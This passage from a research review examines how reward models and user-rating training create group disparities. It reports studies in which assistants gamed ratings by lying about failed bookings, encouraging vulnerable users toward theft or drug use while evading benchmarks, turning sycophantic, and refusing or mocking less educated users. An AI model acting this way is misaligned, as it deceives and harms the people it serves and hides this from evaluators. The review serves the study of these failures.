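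In the tests, the reward model either chose among multiple-choice answers or reranked a language model's answers. For one small model, Gemma-2-2b, the bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the constraint. The score also fell for two other models. The baselines were the original language models rather than reward models trained on the same data without a constraint, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

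### Finding a fault in one learned number

A fault in the lung allocation score could lie in the blood-type term or the height term. A typical reward model has no separate, named terms like these. Its developers can trace a gap to a stage of training, as Kumar and colleagues did, or to a pattern in the scores, as Demir and colleagues did when they separated the constant preference from the own-prompt bonus. Neither result identifies a quality, such as warmth or detail, that the reward model weights wrongly.

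More comparisons may not help. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who do not pay full attention to every answer and sometimes fall back on habits, such as choosing a familiar format. A Bradley–Terry model can fit such a habit perfectly, and comparisons alone cannot distinguish it from a considered preference. If raters chose mainstream English out of habit, the reward model would learn to score it higher, and the data would not show that the raters had never thought about it. The triage rule had the same ambiguity, but it arose from the agent's choices rather than people's.

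Some reward models do produce separate scores. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for examining reward models, one called ArmoRM gives each answer 19 scores for different objectives. A second component reads the prompt and assigns 19 weights that add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted combination, after a correction for known biases. Leaving out that correction, it resembles the weighted sum in the first section, except that the weights depend on the prompt:

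R(x, y) = w1(x)·r1(x, y) + ... + w19(x)·r19(x, y)

A gap between groups can come from the weights even if every score is the same for both groups. Suppose a reward model scores answers on helpfulness and caution. A direct answer scores 4 and 2, and a guarded one scores 3 and 4. If the prompt mentions a man, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the direct answer wins by 3.4 to 3.3. If it mentions a woman, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so the guarded answer wins by 3.5 to 3.0. Training with GRPO would make the language model more guarded when a prompt mentions a woman. Using weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for every prompt would remove the difference, with the guarded answer winning by 3.4 to 3.2 in both cases.

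Researchers have compared such models by group, but apparently only on their overall scores. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested ArmoRM and seven other reward models on expert-written abstracts from eight academic fields, which stood in for social groups. Every model's average score differed significantly between fields. ArmoRM had the smallest gap relative to its average score, at 10%. But each abstract answered a different prompt, so the gaps may reflect per-prompt constants, which GRPO would cancel. The percentage is also hard to interpret for a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, because adding a constant to every score would change the percentage without changing any ranking.

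*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also includes ArmoRM. Across 24 models, higher scores on a general benchmark were associated with less stereotyping by race and religion, but not by gender. Some overall bias scores were close to zero only because biases about gender and religion cancelled each other out. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) examines separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but compares them between preferred and rejected answers, not between groups.

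The missing test is to repeat the swapped-prompt experiment on each of ArmoRM's 19 scores and weights. If the own-prompt bonus appeared mainly in the weights, the developers could hold them constant across groups and repeat the training. If it appeared in the helpfulness score, they would have located the bonus but not explained it, because that score is learned and could reflect either what helps different users or raters' assumptions about what those users need.

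## Chat assistants trained on user ratings: harm concentrated in a minority of users

The reward models in the last section learned from people's comparisons of two answers. A chat company can also use its own users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, to reward its model. Most users may mark down bad advice, but someone who wants approval for a harmful plan may give a good rating to an assistant that approves it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such users "gameable", meaning that a model can get good ratings from them by harmful means.

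Unlike race or sex, gameability describes how a person responds to the assistant. It may vary by topic, and companies have no record of it. The outcome compared between the groups here is harm, which does not appear in the reward.

### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which a good rating and a good answer can come apart:

- Therapy: users discuss a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft.
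- Booking: the assistant tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure.
- Advice: users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- Politics: users ask questions that reveal their own views.

Language models simulated the users and rated the assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 1 to 10. Meta had already trained this model to behave safely. In each round, it held 160 conversations per environment. The top sixteenth by rating counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) then made answers like the thumbs-up ones more likely and answers like the thumbs-down ones less likely. Unlike Bradley–Terry training, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

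When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. It also encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling habit to take medication from work and sell it, calling this "a temporary loan".

Not everyone seeking therapy would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also trained assistants on mixed populations in that setting. Each user had a profile, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

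The researchers also gave one user, a restaurant owner, two different profiles. One described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, and in the other, he was willing to examine his addiction's effect on his family. An assistant trained with 10% gameable users urged him to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts when it had the first profile, but advised against it when it had the second.

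### A higher average rating and a harmed minority

A constructed example shows why targeting pays. Suppose users with a risky plan rate two kinds of answer as follows:

| | Candid answer | Encouraging answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 8 | 3 |
| Gameable users (2%) | 4 | 9 |

An assistant that is candid with everyone has an average rating of 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92. If it encourages only the gameable users, the average rises to 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02. Every gameable user now gets harmful advice, but 98% of conversations are as good as before. A reviewer reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and the new assistant would score higher in a live test based on ratings.

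Standard benchmarks missed the problem too. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. The test prompts don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Targeting requires a way to recognise gameable users. In the example, encouraging a user raises the expected reward only if they are more likely than not to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The profiles easily met this standard.

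In further tests without user profiles, the assistant could still tell the groups apart when their messages made the difference fairly clear. When the messages were more ambiguous, it did so poorly in a single exchange but well over two. When both groups started with identical messages, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. But half of the users in these tests were gameable, so even a slight cue would make one group more likely than the other. The results therefore don't show that an assistant could identify a 2% minority from subtle hints.

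### Results with other models

Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) then used GRPO to train eleven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings in which half the users were gameable. A separate language model rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 10. They measured the gap by subtracting the average harm to other users from the average harm to gameable users.

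Larger models had smaller gaps in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap) but larger gaps in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and larger gaps. The pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only after they also stated users' vulnerability outright and made the two groups' writing styles alike. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to explicit warnings but also to be better at exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

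The gap also depended on the model's earlier training. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training developed large gaps in the therapy setting, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harmful behaviour. Safe strategies could also earn higher ratings, so a rating term that rewards harm does not make it inevitable. For example, answers that included a question for the user tended to score higher in the therapy and advice settings.

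These eleven models date from 2024 or earlier. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the slightly newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that harm can also spread beyond the susceptible group. Its simulated users talked through personal problems, and some wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the assistant could not see which ones. The researchers kept the reward formula the same and varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0 to 50%.

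The trained models were tested on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with the community's verdicts as the standard. For every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the rate at which the models cleared at-fault posters of blame rose by 3–4 percentage points. That rate was 34% before training and 34–36% after training without validation-seekers. Asking for honesty barely helped. Across the runs with about 25% or 50% validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request.

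When Zhang and colleagues instead revealed each user's goal during training, the assistant learned to target validation-seekers. It cleared them of blame at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users who were at fault. The same flaw in the ratings can therefore produce a large gap between groups or almost none, depending on what information the assistant has about its users. An auditor who looked only for a gap would miss the flaw when it affects the most people.

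Zhang and colleagues also took six publicly released models that had been trained for empathy and compared each with the model it started from. Five had become more likely to clear at-fault posters who asked for honesty. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the models differed from their starting points in other ways. All the models in these experiments are much smaller than today's leading assistants.

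### A faulty rating or a missing penalty?

The contrast between groups in the therapy setting points to the rating term. No user's reward included a penalty for harm, yet the assistant behaved well with users who were not gameable, so the lack of a penalty can't explain the contrast by itself. The groups differed in their profiles and in how they rated answers.

One of the follow-up tests separates these two differences. Williams and colleagues removed the descriptions of gullibility and instead described gameable users as liking red and other users as liking blue. The assistant learned to harm the users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Nothing about liking red would lead a safety-trained model to encourage someone to gamble, so the assistant must have learned from the users' ratings to treat the two groups differently.

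But the reward could still lack a term. In the constructed example, subtracting 6 points from every encouraging answer would lower the gameable users' rating of it from 9 to 3, below the 4 they give a candid answer, so the assistant would be candid with everyone. Replacing the gameable users' ratings with those of other users would also close the whole gap. Removing either term did the same for the triage agent at k = 1.5. Closing the gap with a penalty therefore would not show that the ratings were sound.

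An experiment could separate the explanations by asking the same users to rate the same answers again some weeks later, once they know how things turned out. Developers would train four assistants, on immediate or later ratings, each with and without a penalty for harm. If the later ratings stopped the harm without a penalty, the original problem was that users rated the answers too soon. If the harm continued under the later ratings and stopped only with the penalty, the reward was missing a term for harm. That could happen with advice on stealing from a shop, since a user who got away with it may still be pleased with the advice a month later, while the shop bears the loss.

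A simpler test for the booking setting would be to tell users, before they rate the conversation, that the booking failed. If the assistant then stopped lying, the problem was that users had been rating conversations without knowing the booking had failed.

Tests of penalties and filters give no clear answer. Williams and colleagues tried discarding conversations that another model judged harmful. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant replaced its lies with subtle attempts to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it made the assistant look better on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues penalised approval of users who wanted to reflect on their behaviour. With the goals still hidden, approval fell in one training run, rose in another and had mixed results in a third.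 They did not test the exact penalty on agreement proposed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). A penalty may fail because it measures harm badly, so its failure doesn't show that the ratings are the only problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

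A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

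According to the account, OpenAI's offline tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The account does not give the rate of sycophancy before or after the update, the weights on the reward signals, or results from a version without the new signal.

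OpenAI also introduced the new signal alongside changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations), fresher training data and other adjustments. It said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have caused the problem. Withdrawing the update removed all the changes at once, so it can show that something in the update was responsible, but not which part. Before the withdrawal, OpenAI had also reduced much of the problem by editing the model's standing instructions, without changing the reward.

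Memory is worth testing separately because it could give the model the kind of cue that the profiles provided in the therapy setting. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI could train the update with and without the rating signal, keeping the other reward weights and the data fixed, and run both versions with memory on and off.

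OpenAI's published account doesn't compare groups of users either. The company was concerned about mental health and emotional reliance, but it did not report whether the harmful answers went mainly to vulnerable people. The incident may have been closer to the general shift that Zhang and colleagues found than to the targeting in the therapy simulations.

### A cleaner comparison at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied a similar reward term on its own. They trained a model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then used this prediction to train three versions of a chat model, varying its weight while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions.

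| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because only one weight differed, the heart term must have caused the extra goodbyes. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had not finished. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar bias in thumbs-up ratings. Its developers decided against training directly on predicted user reactions and used them only to help rank candidate answers. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours separately,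 so developers can see which one a model is exploiting.

Meta's experiment connects a behaviour to a reward term, but it doesn't show who was worse off. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but these figures compare ratings across types of conversation and don't measure harm to particular groups of users. To look for a harmed minority, Meta could identify users who seemed dependent on the chatbot before the test and compare the advice they received from each version. It would have to identify them from conversations before the test, because a more flattering assistant might make people more dependent.

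### Worse answers without a known reward cause

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from a disparity in finished models. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, but the researchers tested models from 2024: GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. In one test, the biographies in each pair differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of school science questions each model answered correctly.

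| | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| US, more educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| US, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Claude's accuracy dropped sharply for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with any biography than with none, and it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one, so comparing its scores with the no-biography score would overstate the effect of education.

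These percentages count refusals as failures. Across all the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. It declined to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the question correctly for others.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could contribute in two ways, alongside biased training data. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that match their misconceptions, and training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. The researchers did not train any models to test these ideas.

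The explanation based on raters is incomplete. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on average across raters. Poorly informed raters would then make answers worse for everyone. Their ratings could teach a model to treat less educated users differently only if the prompts revealed the rater's education, as they might when people rate their own conversations.

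Tracing Claude's gap to a reward term would require several kinds of data:

- Answers to the same questions and biographies from versions of the model saved before and after each stage of training. If the gap was there before training on rewards began, the reward did not create it.
- Separate counts of wrong answers and refusals, which may come from different reward terms.
- The score that each reward term gives to a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal under each biography. As in the last section, the useful figures are differences between answers to the same prompt. If a safety term favoured refusing the less educated Iranian but answering the more educated one, it would be a suspect.
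- An ablation of the suspected term, from the same starting model.

The researchers also acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures in places, so the size of the gap among real users would have to be measured separately. Outsiders can already make part of the before-and-after comparison for Llama 3, because Meta has published both the base model and the chat version. They would need Anthropic's cooperation to do the same for Claude, which had the largest gap between more and less educated users.
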